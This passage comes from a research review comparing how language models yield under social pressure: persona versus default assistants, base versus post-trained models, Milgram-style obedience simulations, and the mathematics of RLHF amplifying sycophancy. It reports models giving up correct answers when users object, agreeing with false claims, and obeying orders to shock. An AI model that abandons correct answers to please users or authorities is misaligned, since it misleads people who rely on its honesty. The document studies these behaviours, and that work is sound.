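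The default assistant appears in the study as a nuisance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept responding with apologies and statements that it couldn't pretend, so the researchers dropped it. GPT-4o produced nine safety refusals as the Teacher with no traits, five as the least agreeable Teacher and one as the most agreeable. The assistant may have interrupted the story more often when it had less of a character to play, but the most agreeable Teacher's runs were too short to offer many chances to refuse.

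The researchers also filtered out runs that departed from the story, which probably removed most of these refusals from the averages. If they had counted each refusal as a Teacher who stopped at once, the baseline would have been lower. The 0.84 therefore describes a human character with no stated temperament, and the assistant's own rate could be well below it.

### Agreeable to whom?

Zakazov and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue and others in which more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. In the models, agreeableness had the opposite effect, and conscientiousness made no significant difference. GPT-4o's most agreeable Teachers all withdrew before the 315-volt level, where the Learner starts pounding on the wall.

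The difference may lie in whom the agreeable person is trying to please. Someone who dislikes conflict may find it hard to contradict the experimenter. The models' agreeable Teachers were concerned for the Learner instead, and often apologised for the shocks. Zakazov and colleagues think the trait worked as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the Teacher was. A list of kind adjectives probably suggests the kind of story character who wouldn't electrocute someone.

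Agreeableness therefore has opposite effects on conformity and obedience. Bose's agreeable persona followed the group more often, while Zakazov's agreeable Teacher obeyed the Experimenter less. gpt-oss-120B's default and GPT-4o's baseline Teacher both have a position of about 0.85, but this is close to the agreeable persona in the line task and to the least agreeable Teacher in the shock task. The position measure compares rates and doesn't show the assistant's temperament.

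The assistant's position can also change when a developer updates a model. Zakazov and colleagues compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was less inclined to violent actions and reacted much more strongly to the "most agreeable" prompt.

### Demographic personas and one partner who disagrees

*From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) comes closest to comparing demographic personas with a true default. Li, Liu and Feng gave three models a one-line persona with one of five genders or four races, and told them to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. They also ran every test with no persona.

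They used two tasks. In problem solving, two agents start with conflicting ready-made answers to a graduate-level science question, one of them correct. Each agent sees the other's reasoning and may then change its answer. Across 455 questions, each persona started once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. In persuasion, one agent starts with a stance on one of 854 debatable claims, and the other argues against it.

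Li and colleagues report "insistence", the percentage of trials on which an agent keeps its position. Subtracting insistence from 100 gives the yielding rate. In every case below, the partner had no persona, so only the identity of the agent under pressure changed.

| Task | Model | Default (%) | Lowest persona (%) | Highest persona (%) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | GPT-4o | 82.7 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 0.53 |
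| Problem solving | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 48.0 | 58.3 | −0.70 |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek V3 | 57.2 | 52.6 | 56.2 | 1.28 |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | 67.9 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3 | 30.0 | 39.6 | 0.86 |
| Persuasion | DeepSeek V3 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 0.92 |

In persuasion, all three defaults are in the upper part of the range. In problem solving, the three models have nothing in common.

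GPT-4o's position of 0.53 also combines two opposite results. Its default yielded more than all five gender personas and less than all four race personas, which puts it at 1.90 against the gender personas alone and −0.84 against the race personas alone. Testing only gender personas would therefore suggest that a persona makes GPT-4o yield less, while testing only race personas would suggest the opposite.

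Many of these differences are small. With about 900 problem-solving trials per persona, two rates can easily differ by two or three points by chance. The gap between Gemini's default and its personas is much larger. The default kept an initially correct answer 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the firmest persona.

Li and colleagues conclude that the personas affect the interaction rather than the model's ability, and for Gemini this seems right. When Gemini answered the same questions with no partner, its accuracy with a persona differed from the default's by an average of only 0.8 points for gender and 1.9 for race. Lower competence therefore seems unlikely to explain why Gemini's personas yielded more.

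These yielding rates are much higher than the 13.3 per cent that Soffer and colleagues found with seven wrong peers. One reason is that half of the agents start with the wrong answer, so changing it is often sensible. Among agents that started with the right answer, GPT-4o's default still gave it up 76.3 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V3's 40.2 per cent and Gemini's 27.9 per cent. On this measure, the defaults' positions are 0.45, 0.77 and −0.66 respectively, so DeepSeek's default is no longer outside the range of its personas.

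The questions were also very hard, and the agent had to defend an answer that another model may have written. In the persuasion task, Li and colleagues told the agent being pressured to state its stance without reasons, because otherwise Gemini and DeepSeek were very unlikely to change their stance in the first round. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing a default with its personas, but they would exaggerate how easily these models yield to pressure in ordinary use.

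The partner's identity had a larger effect than the agent's own in all three models. In persuasion, GPT-4o's default yielded to a White persuader 66.4 per cent of the time and to an Asian one 78.7 per cent of the time, although the opening arguments were the same. That is a range of 12.3 points, compared with 6.9 points when GPT-4o's own persona changed. The default's position among the personas is therefore meaningful only if they all face the same partner.

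### Larger sets of characters

A set of nine personas can easily leave out the extremes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) compared a generic assistant with 275 trait personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, in 13 small models of up to 20 billion parameters. Each persona had a description of 50 to 100 words. A user stated an opinion on a subject such as ethics or politics and asked the model to agree. A program scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

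In nine of the 13 models, the assistant agreed with users more than the average persona did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an assistant and averaged 0.05 across its personas, 99.3 per cent of which agreed less than the assistant. Gemma 3 1B was the clearest exception. It scored 0.37 as an assistant and averaged 0.59 across its personas, 94.9 per cent of which agreed more than the assistant. In the other three models, the assistant's score was within 0.03 of the persona average.

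The percentage of personas that yield less than the default is a useful alternative to the position measure. One unusual persona can change the lowest or highest rate a lot, but with 275 personas it changes this percentage by less than half a point.

Agreeable personas agreed with users more than disagreeable ones in nine of the 13 models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the agreeable personas agreed less than the default assistant. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona may reduce sycophancy by giving the model a character to maintain. If so, assigning a model even an agreeable persona would make it less accommodating.

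Their scoring may explain part of the gap. The program looked for keywords and stock patterns, which catch an assistant's "I agree" more easily than a sarcastic critic's passing agreement. Many of the opinions also have no right answer, so a model can agree with them without being wrong. The test measures how readily a model sides with a user on matters of opinion, whereas Asch's experiments asked people to compare the lengths of lines, which has a right answer.

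Luz de Araujo and Roth have the best design for finding where a default falls among personas, although they measured accuracy and bias rather than yielding. Their 193 prompts include 30 wordings of "helpful assistant", which the other studies lack. These wordings all assign roughly the same character, so the differences between their scores show how much a model reacts to wording alone. The personas' scores varied more than that in the tests of both accuracy and bias, so there is a real range of characters in which to place the default.

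Even in that design, the default's rank varied by task. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the empty prompt ranked first of the 193 by average score across all seven models. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, it ranked 127th for accuracy. There is no reason to expect its rank for yielding to be more consistent across tasks.

### Do personas bring models closer to people?

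Researchers often add personas hoping the model will behave more like the people it portrays. If this works, the human rate should be closer to the personas' rates than to the default's. The next two studies compared models with and without personas against people doing the same task, though neither study measured yielding.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,017 adults play a game in which they watched one player split 30 points with another, sometimes unfairly. Participants could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. For each of four models, Liu and colleagues then created 1,017 agents, each with the age, gender and psychological test scores of one participant, including scores for sensitivity to injustice and symptoms of depression.

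The experiment also included 1,017 agents per model without personas. The agents with personas were closer to people in how their reported emotions related to their decisions, but they were still much harsher. The odds that an agent would punish were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models tended to punish any unequal split, even 16 points to 14, and their decisions depended less on the cost.

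In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how often two players give the same answer to a request such as naming a city. With no reason to match, pairs of people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time and two copies of the same model 58 per cent. When players earned a reward for giving different answers, the rates fell to 4 per cent for people and 27 per cent for models.

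The researchers then took the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants, and told 14 of the models that they were playing for a person with those characteristics. The models' results moved closer to the human results, but the models were still much worse than people at avoiding each other's answers.

Demographic personas may vary less than the people they describe, which affects the position measure. If 50 personas with different ages and jobs still tend to name the same city, they may also tend to yield at similar rates. The range of persona rates would then be narrow, and the default assistant's rate could fall outside it while still being well within the range of real people. Asch's students ranged from never following the majority to always following it, a wider spread than any demographic personas in these studies have shown.

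### The experiment that is missing

No study appears to have tested both a set of demographic personas and a bare default assistant against a unanimous wrong majority or under orders to give shocks. Li and colleagues tested both, but the pressure came from a single partner. Bose tested a default assistant but only two personas, both defined by temperament. Zakazov and colleagues had an authority give orders, but they tested no demographic personas and no assistant.

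*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares sycophancy with no persona information against sycophancy with a demographic profile in the system prompt. The profile describes the user, as the stored memory of a chat product would, so the experiment tests how the assistant treats different people. It does not provide the missing comparison between the default assistant and assigned personas.

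Researchers could run the conformity half of the missing experiment with existing materials, using Soffer's version of the task with unlabelled peers and the 193 prompts from Luz de Araujo and Roth. Each prompt would also need a run without peers, since some personas make a model much less accurate and their errors could be counted as conformity. Only half of the trials should name Asch's experiment, because naming it can completely change a default assistant's conformity rate.

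Soffer and colleagues ran 900 trials for each model. Running that many for each prompt would take about 174,000 short replies per model, not counting the solo runs. The margin of error for a single prompt with a rate of 13.3 per cent would be about two points either way, which is precise enough for most comparisons but not for the position measure. If all 162 personas had exactly the same true rate, chance alone would spread their observed rates from about 10 to about 16 per cent, and the default would be given a position within a range produced entirely by chance. The experimenters could avoid this by using half of the trials to find the lowest and highest personas and the other half to measure their rates.

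The obedience half needs more care, because a default assistant may refuse to take part in the scene. Pihlakas and Dagohoy wrote the opening lines in which Alice goes along with the experiment, and the Haifa team told reluctant agents to imagine being human. The missing experiment would instead describe the task to the assistant directly, ask it to begin, and count "I can't do this because I'm an AI" as a refusal. The personas would get the same request with one added sentence about who they are. Each prompt should have about 300 runs, so that if no run were completed, the true completion rate would be at most about 1 in 100.

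Both halves would also need human participants. The researchers could follow Liu and colleagues and give each participant the same text task as the models, then build a persona from that participant's questionnaire answers. This would show where the default assistant's rate falls among those of real people as well as personas, and it would replace the human rates from Asch's classroom and Milgram's laboratory with rates from the task the models did.

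## Does post-training make the assistant yield?

Post-training makes models more likely to drop an answer when a user objects, but it seems to make them less likely to go along with a wrong majority. Both findings come from comparing a base model with the assistants developers made from it. An assistant starts with its base model's parameters, so if the two yield at different rates on the same prompts, the later training must have caused the difference.

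Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is difficult because experimenters have to find a format in which the base model answers at all, and the format can change how much it yields. Post-training also has several stages, including supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the kind that people, or another model, preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains on the pairs without first building a separate model to score replies. A few developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, after each stage, so outsiders can see when a behaviour appears.

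### Early results that disagreed

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models prompts in which a user stated an opinion about politics, philosophy or language research and then asked what the model thought. Large base models already tended to agree with the user. Later papers disagree on how preference training affected that tendency. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, it neither increased the tendency nor removed it. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe the same results as an increase in one place, and as no reduction and sometimes an increase in another.

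Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models, which have between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, and on versions that Google had trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned 8-billion model repeated the user's opinion 26.0 per cent more often than its base version. Increasing the size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate by 19.8 per cent, and increasing it to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0 per cent. The instruction tuning used worked examples of language tasks and no human ratings, so a model can become more agreeable without being rewarded for pleasing people. Wei and colleagues suspect that the examples didn't teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

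Wei and colleagues also tested the models on sums. Without a user's opinion, all but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected claims such as "1 + 1 = 956446" nearly every time. When the user, introduced as a professor of mathematics, agreed with the claim, the models tended to agree too. They then trained the models further on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's view of it. The larger models returned to near-perfect accuracy on the sums, so later training can remove the tendency to agree as well as strengthen it.

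Another 2023 replication, cited in *Locating Sycophancy*, ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. So base models from two other companies sided with users, but OpenAI's hardly did.

### Separating the push from the lead

Jiarui Yao and colleagues, who wrote *Locating Sycophancy*, blame part of the disagreement on the usual measure, which is how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends on how strongly a claim pulls on the model and on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They measure the two separately, using the probabilities a model gives to the lettered options of a multiple-choice question:

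gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the claimed answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model's firmness is the gap between its top answer and the claimed answer without the claim. The model flips when the claimed answer becomes its top choice, which requires a push at least as large as that gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and a rival answer, B, 0.20, so the odds are 3 to 1. Its post-trained descendant gives the same two answers 0.96 and 0.02, so the odds are 48 to 1. A user then writes "I think the answer is B", which lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in both models, dividing the odds by about 4.5. The base model's odds fall to about 2 to 3, and it switches to B. The assistant's odds fall to about 11 to 1, and it keeps its answer. A researcher who counted only switched answers would call the assistant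 more independent, although the user's claim changed the log-odds equally in both models.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five lineages. OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, both from the Allen Institute for AI, have a checkpoint for each training stage. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B have only a base model and a released assistant. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, so there are four base models in all. The team took questions from four multiple-choice datasets and asked each one without a claim, then with 40 different sentences naming an option, once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. They ran every model both on plain text and in its chat format with no system message. The second setup gives the default assistant when the model is post-trained.

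Every base model already deferred to claims, and it ranked sources in much the same order as the assistants trained from it. A professor's statement moved it further than a statement from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons of this kind and tested them on five pairs of base model and assistant, using four datasets. The direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases.

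Much of the push comes from the mere mention of an option and has little to do with anyone's credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't claim that B is correct, yet it produced between half and all of the push that the professor's statement did. In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion produced only about one unit more push than this bare mention (one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7). Post-training widened the difference to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama family.

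Post-training also made models much firmer, multiplying the lead of a model's favourite answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, although accuracy usually rose by only a few points. The assistants therefore flipped less often than their base models when a claim came before the question, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard. The larger leads protect wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad advice. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in six families. According to Yao and colleagues, it also found that tuning mainly makes models firmer and does little to reduce how hard claims push them.

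### A study that finds the opposite

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where deference comes from. They gave base models and their assistants questions containing misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, a distracting fact or a made-up earlier reply from the assistant. A model counted as flipping if it answered correctly without the cue and gave the cue's answer with it. The Llama 3.1 8B base model flipped 11 times and its assistant about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model flipped at most 4 per cent as many times as the assistant.

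Gupta's five base models include all four that Yao and colleagues tested, so different models cannot explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues suggest that Gupta's results reflect flip rates, while they measured what underlies those rates. But when a claim preceded the question, their base models flipped more than the assistants did, contrary to Gupta's results.

The prompts may be responsible. Yao and colleagues ended each one with the word "Answer:", which gives a text predictor an obvious place to write a letter. Gupta and colleagues gave the base model the same text they gave the assistant. They also report how many answers flipped, but not how many questions each model first got right. A base model that answered few questions correctly in that format would have few chances to flip, so its count would be low even if the cues strongly affected it.

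Gupta and colleagues also used a probe to predict, from the base model's internal activity alone, which questions the assistant would flip on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.70 when the cue was a user's suggested answer and 0.54 on the same questions with the suggestion removed. The other kinds of cue left hardly any trace in the base model's activity. A suggested answer is also the cue closest to the claims that Yao and colleagues used, so this result reduces the conflict between the two papers without removing it.

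The fifth family, Qwen2.5 7B, reversed the pattern. Its base model flipped about 5,580 times and its assistant about 3,680. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter the pre-training text and write some of it. They can't test whether this caused the difference, but a base model trained on a lot of assistant-written text may already behave like an assistant before post-training begins. If so, comparing the base model with the assistant underestimates the effect of assistant training.

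### When the user objects

In Yao and colleagues' other experiment, the user responds to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." For each model, the team sorted the correctly answered questions into fifths by firmness and recorded how often the model gave up its answer.

The base models gave up almost none of the fifth of answers they held most firmly and at most 20 per cent of each other fifth, except that Qwen2.5's base model gave up more in its two least firm fifths. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and the Llama assistant gave up nearly all of them. Even in the firmest fifth, the assistants gave up between 6 and 52 per cent. The base figures come from three models because OLMo 2's base model stopped replying with a letter in the second turn.

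If the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question had moved them on only 12 to 52 per cent. For most of the models, the firmness of the original answer made little difference, and all three post-trained versions of OLMo 2 switched on every one of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing the user's claim as evidence would change its firmest answers less often than its weakest. Qwen2.5's assistant did behave that way, switching on nearly all of its weakest answers and about a quarter of its firmest.

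Base models can also switch answers when the user names an alternative. The Llama base model switched about half of its answers, regardless of how confident it was in them. Post-training clearly adds a tendency to give in to a user who disagrees without naming an alternative.

It is less clear which stage of post-training adds this tendency. Tülu 3 gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation then lowered the rate. OLMo 2's rate rose at every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy emerged at the DPO stage in the next-generation OLMo 3 7B. Replacing DPO with any of six other methods that learn from contrasts between good and bad replies left the model at least as sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspect training examples made little difference to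 sycophancy, although the same filter worked well against other unwanted behaviours. This suggests that sycophancy does not come from a small batch of obviously flattering examples that a developer could delete.

These results come from small models that answered with a single letter in two-turn conversations. A model that reasons before it replies may behave differently, as Soffer's models did under group pressure.

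### How preference training can increase agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when preference training should make a model more agreeable. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model trained on raters' choices scores the assistant's replies. Training shifts the assistant towards high-scoring replies while keeping it close to the starting model.

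In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e raised to the power of its reward times a weight, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The weight sets how hard training pushes towards reward. If every agreeing reply earns the same reward, and every correcting reply earns a reward lower by d, the share of agreeing replies becomes:

new share = p × e^(weight × d) ÷ (p × e^(weight × d) + 1 − p)

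Here p is the share of agreeing replies before training. Suppose a user states something false and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time. If agreeing replies earn a reward higher by 1 and the weight is 1, the new share is (0.3 × 2.718) ÷ (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7), or about 54 per cent. In a common kind of reward model, a difference of 1 means that raters preferred the agreeing reply 73 per cent of the time. In this example, that preference is enough to make a model that usually corrected the user usually agree instead. Doubling the weight raises the share to 76 per cent.

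Under the same formula, agreement falls from 30 per cent to about 14 if correcting replies earn the higher reward by the same margin. Preference training therefore raises agreement when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones, and lowers it when they are under-represented. DPO could reduce Tülu 3's capitulation and increase OLMo 2's in this way if the two sets of preference data treat agreement differently.

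In practice, rewards vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones, so average scores can mislead. When the weight is large, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can raise the agreement rate even if correcting replies score better on average. Choosing the highest-reward draft of several has a similar effect to training. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward differences were common and that the models drifted in every configuration they considered.

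Preference training amplifies agreement that is already there. If the starting model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, a reward difference of 1 at a weight of 1 raises the rate to just 2.7 per cent. This makes it hard to explain capitulation by RLHF alone. On their firmest answers, base models almost never gave in to a bare objection, while one assistant gave in 52 per cent of the time. If we treat those shares as probabilities for a single question, moving from 1 per cent to 52 requires the weight times the reward difference to be about 4.7, compared with 1 in the example.

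The supervised stage can close much of that gap because it needs no reward. Its example dialogues may show an assistant apologising and reconsidering when a user complains, and a model that copies them would give in fairly often even before preference training begins. That would fit Tülu 3, whose capitulation peaked before preference training.

### Wrong majorities

The main comparison of base and instruction-tuned models under group pressure is *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested both versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The prompt described the model as one of several participants in an experiment, listed the others' identical wrong answers and requested its own. For factual questions, the study included only those the model had answered correctly alone.

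Instruction tuning reduced conformity in all four families, by a large amount in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Mistral and Qwen2 had less room to improve because they conformed little even as base models. These low rates depend on the test, however, since the post-trained Qwen2 7B copied its peers almost every time in Weng's experiment.

This is the reverse of what happens when a user objects, and the model's confidence in its initial answer may be the reason. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where they had been less confident. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, conformity across 57 school and professional subjects rose as accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.78). Post-training makes a model more confident in its initial answer, so it should reduce conformity even if the group's influence is just as strong. Zhu and colleagues counted changed answers and did not measure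 how strongly the group influenced the model, so their results can't show whether assistants give a majority less weight or start out more confident.

A base model may also conform partly because it is continuing a pattern. After five lines in which participants choose B, a sixth line choosing B is likely, whoever is supposed to be speaking. This tendency persists after post-training. Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 paid heavy attention to the repeated letter, and that models conformed less when a short summary replaced the list of identical answers. When the other participants gave a mix of wrong answers, Llama's accuracy hardly changed.

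If post-training lowers conformity, it would partly explain the modest rates that Soffer and colleagues found for assistants without personas. They tested only post-trained models, so their results can't confirm this.

### Whether post-training stops sycophancy from growing

A different kind of experiment also suggests that post-training can protect a model. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, study methods that train a model to answer consistently across drafts, wordings or formats, usually with its own outputs as the correct answers. Such methods appeal to developers because they need few human labels.

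Africa and Mani first trained models to be sycophantic, using conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it. Then they tested whether the models would also confirm wrong proposals. After consistency training, the rate of sycophantic replies rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the Llama 3.1 base models and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects against this kind of increase in sycophancy.

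The models had learned to confirm users' answers shortly before the test, so the experiment shows how easily an implanted habit spreads during further training, not how often the models would naturally yield. The instruction-tuned Llama models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the protection might come from the example dialogues rather than from human preferences. The user also made the claim before the model had answered. When Yao's user objected to answers already given, the 8-billion Llama assistant, one of the models in which the habit did not grow, gave up nearly all its least firm ones.

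### Uncertainty and conflict avoidance

Some of what looks like a trained habit of pleasing could be ordinary uncertainty. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models each question 100 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each question 50 times. They counted a model as certain about a question if it gave the same answer every time. They then offered the model a new option that was always wrong and asked whether it wanted to keep its answer or switch.

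Across the four sets of questions, the seven models switched on average 10 to 29 per cent of the time when they were certain and 30 to 40 per cent when they were not. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference, on economics questions, where it switched 7.0 per cent of the time when certain and 77.2 per cent when uncertain. On the same questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5 per cent of the time when certain and 21.9 per cent when uncertain.

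Uncertainty predicts well which answers a model will give up, but it accounts for only a small part of the switching. Excluding every question on which a model was uncertain lowers the average switching rate by two to three percentage points, for example from 31.3 to 29.0 per cent on medical diagnoses. Most of the switching happened on questions where the model had given the same answer every time.

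Guo and colleagues attribute that remaining share to preference training. They tested only post-trained models, so this is an assumption, although it fits what Yao and colleagues found when a user merely objected. It fits less well with their results when the user named an alternative, as Guo's prompts did, because the Llama base model then switched about half the time even on its firmest answers. Guo's models were also far less compliant than Yao's, which switched on at least 61 per cent of questions. Guo's models were larger and mostly newer, and the prompt explicitly offered them the choice of keeping their answer.

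Another possibility is that assistants yield to avoid conflict. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put a Gemma 2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure, each with four different system prompts. Three described characters who agree with people, one out of warmth, one to win approval and one out of anxiety about disagreement, and the fourth was neutral. The model's internal activity fell into four cleanly separated groups, and the neutral group lay closest to the anxious one.

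This explanation fits a bare objection better than any other kind of pressure. The user hasn't proposed an answer that the model could adopt to win approval, so the model can end the disagreement only by withdrawing its own. But Jain and colleagues did not test a base model, so they can't tell whether post-training moved the neutral model towards the anxious character. An AI judge couldn't spot the difference from the replies either. Choosing among five labels, it recognised the conflict-avoidant replies 18.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

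### Users, peers and authorities

The two kinds of user pressure seem to have separate origins: deference to a claim comes from pre-training, and capitulation to an objection comes from post-training. Conformity to peers probably also comes from pre-training, since base models conform more than assistants do. Post-training reduces this conformity, at least by making models firmer. Measuring how much pressure a group exerts on a model at each stage of training would settle whether post-training does more than that, but none of these studies has done so.

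Authority is the least studied of the three, because the evidence covers claims but not orders. Yao and colleagues found that a professor's claim counted for more than an unreliable stranger's in every lineage. Larger models leaned further towards the professor. In the Llama base models, the user's advantage over the professor shrank from 0.75 units at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. This happened in both base models and assistants, so post-training can't be the only cause.

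Casting a base model as an assistant may change whom it defers to. When Yao and colleagues added the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" to the OLMo 2 base model's prompts, the model went from deferring more to the user to deferring more to the professor. Its parameters were unchanged, so the prompt format alone caused the shift. They tested this on only one model.

Obeying an order to hurt someone differs from deferring to a professor's opinion about a multiple-choice question. Post-training could make a model more obedient by training it to follow instructions, or less obedient by training it to refuse harmful requests. None of these comparisons tests which effect is stronger. The versions of Milgram's experiment described earlier don't test this either, because none of them ran a base model alongside the assistant made from it.

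Researchers could adapt Yao's method to test this. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's task already requires the reply to begin with PRESSED or REFUSE, so at each button they could measure how strongly the model favors REFUSE over PRESSED, once with the experimenter's order in the prompt and once without it. The difference would be the effect of the order. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 would make good subjects, since their developers have published a checkpoint for every stage. The prompt would have to stop just before the teacher's reply and allow only one word, because a base model that keeps writing may also write the experimenter's next line, in which the experimenter lets the teacher leave.

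## What do simulator accounts predict about the assistant's yielding?

Post-training seems to make assistants give in more often when a user objects and follow a wrong majority less often. If the assistant is a character, the same character has to explain both changes. Writers who take this view disagree about how settled the character is and whether anything behind the character shapes the replies.

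### A rule that can produce any character

In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls three designs that AI safety writers argued over in the 2010s. An agent pursues a goal without further help, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle only answers questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous Janus argued that OpenAI's GPT language models were none of these.

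Janus sees GPT as a simulator. Someone with a good model of physics could use it to predict how an animal hunts or how a rock falls. The same rules cover both, and they have no goals even though the animal does. Likewise, a language model has a rule for continuing text, and the continuation can contain characters with goals. Janus calls the things the rule produces simulacra.

Alexander retells a story from the essay about a user who asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, GPT was only continuing a text that happened to contain a question. On this view, a base model that follows a wrong majority is only continuing the transcript and hasn't been persuaded of anything.

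Janus calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", which roughly means that it learned to predict text rather than to pursue some other goal that happened to produce good predictions during training. Much of post-training rewards replies that people like rather than accurate predictions. The essay also predates ChatGPT, so its claims apply most directly to base models. Alexander extends them to assistants. He writes that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it ends up simulating a single character, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant, with only the rule behind it.

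One critic thought the essay mostly said obvious things, though they were useful for readers who hadn't noticed them. The essay gives no reason to expect the assistant's yielding rate to be high or low, because a rule that can produce any character is compatible with any rate. It does give a reason to expect the rate to change with the surrounding text.

### Many roles and no final choice

Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describe a less settled assistant. They compare it to the player in 20 questions who thinks of an object for the other player to identify with yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot never picks one and just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. Each answer rules out some objects, and the rest remain possible.

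Shanahan and colleagues think the model acts as a simulator that keeps a set of possible roles open for the chatbot's character. The conversation narrows the set but never reduces it to one role. By this reasoning, post-training would change which roles the conversation starts with and how much weight each has. Shanahan and colleagues don't mean to imply that the model contains an explicit representation of each role.

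On a simulator account, yielding once should make the model more likely to yield again in the same conversation. Suppose that half the weight is on roles that follow a wrong majority 5 per cent of the time, and half on roles that follow it 69 per cent of the time. The average is 37 per cent, close to the rate for Asch's students. If the model yields on the first trial, the weight on the compliant roles rises to 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.05), or 93 per cent, because they are much more likely to give that answer. The chance of yielding on the next trial is then about 65 per cent. At the outset, the chance of never yielding in 12 trials is about 27 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for a respondent who has a 37 per cent chance of yielding on every trial. Of Asch's students, 24 per cent never yielded.

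A set of open roles could reproduce differences between people that separate runs of a single fixed character can't. The usual conformity experiments would miss this, because Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation for every trial, as did Rajasekaran and Vasileiou.

The shock experiment by Pihlakas and Dagohoy kept each run in one conversation. MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused almost at once, but in one run it pressed all twelve buttons. A model with a fixed even chance of pressing each button would do that about once in 4,000 runs. The complete run looks more like a different character taking over from the start, as we'd expect if several roles were open to the model. But a model that repeated its own recent output, as Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect models do, would produce the same run without playing any role.

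### A character that training selects

Marks and colleagues give the most precise version, the persona selection model. On this account, the characters a model learns in pre-training include many possible versions of the assistant. Post-training then works like evidence about which version is the right one. Each example reply adds weight to the versions that would have replied that way and reduces the weight of the others. To predict how the finished system will behave, we should ask what the resulting character would do.

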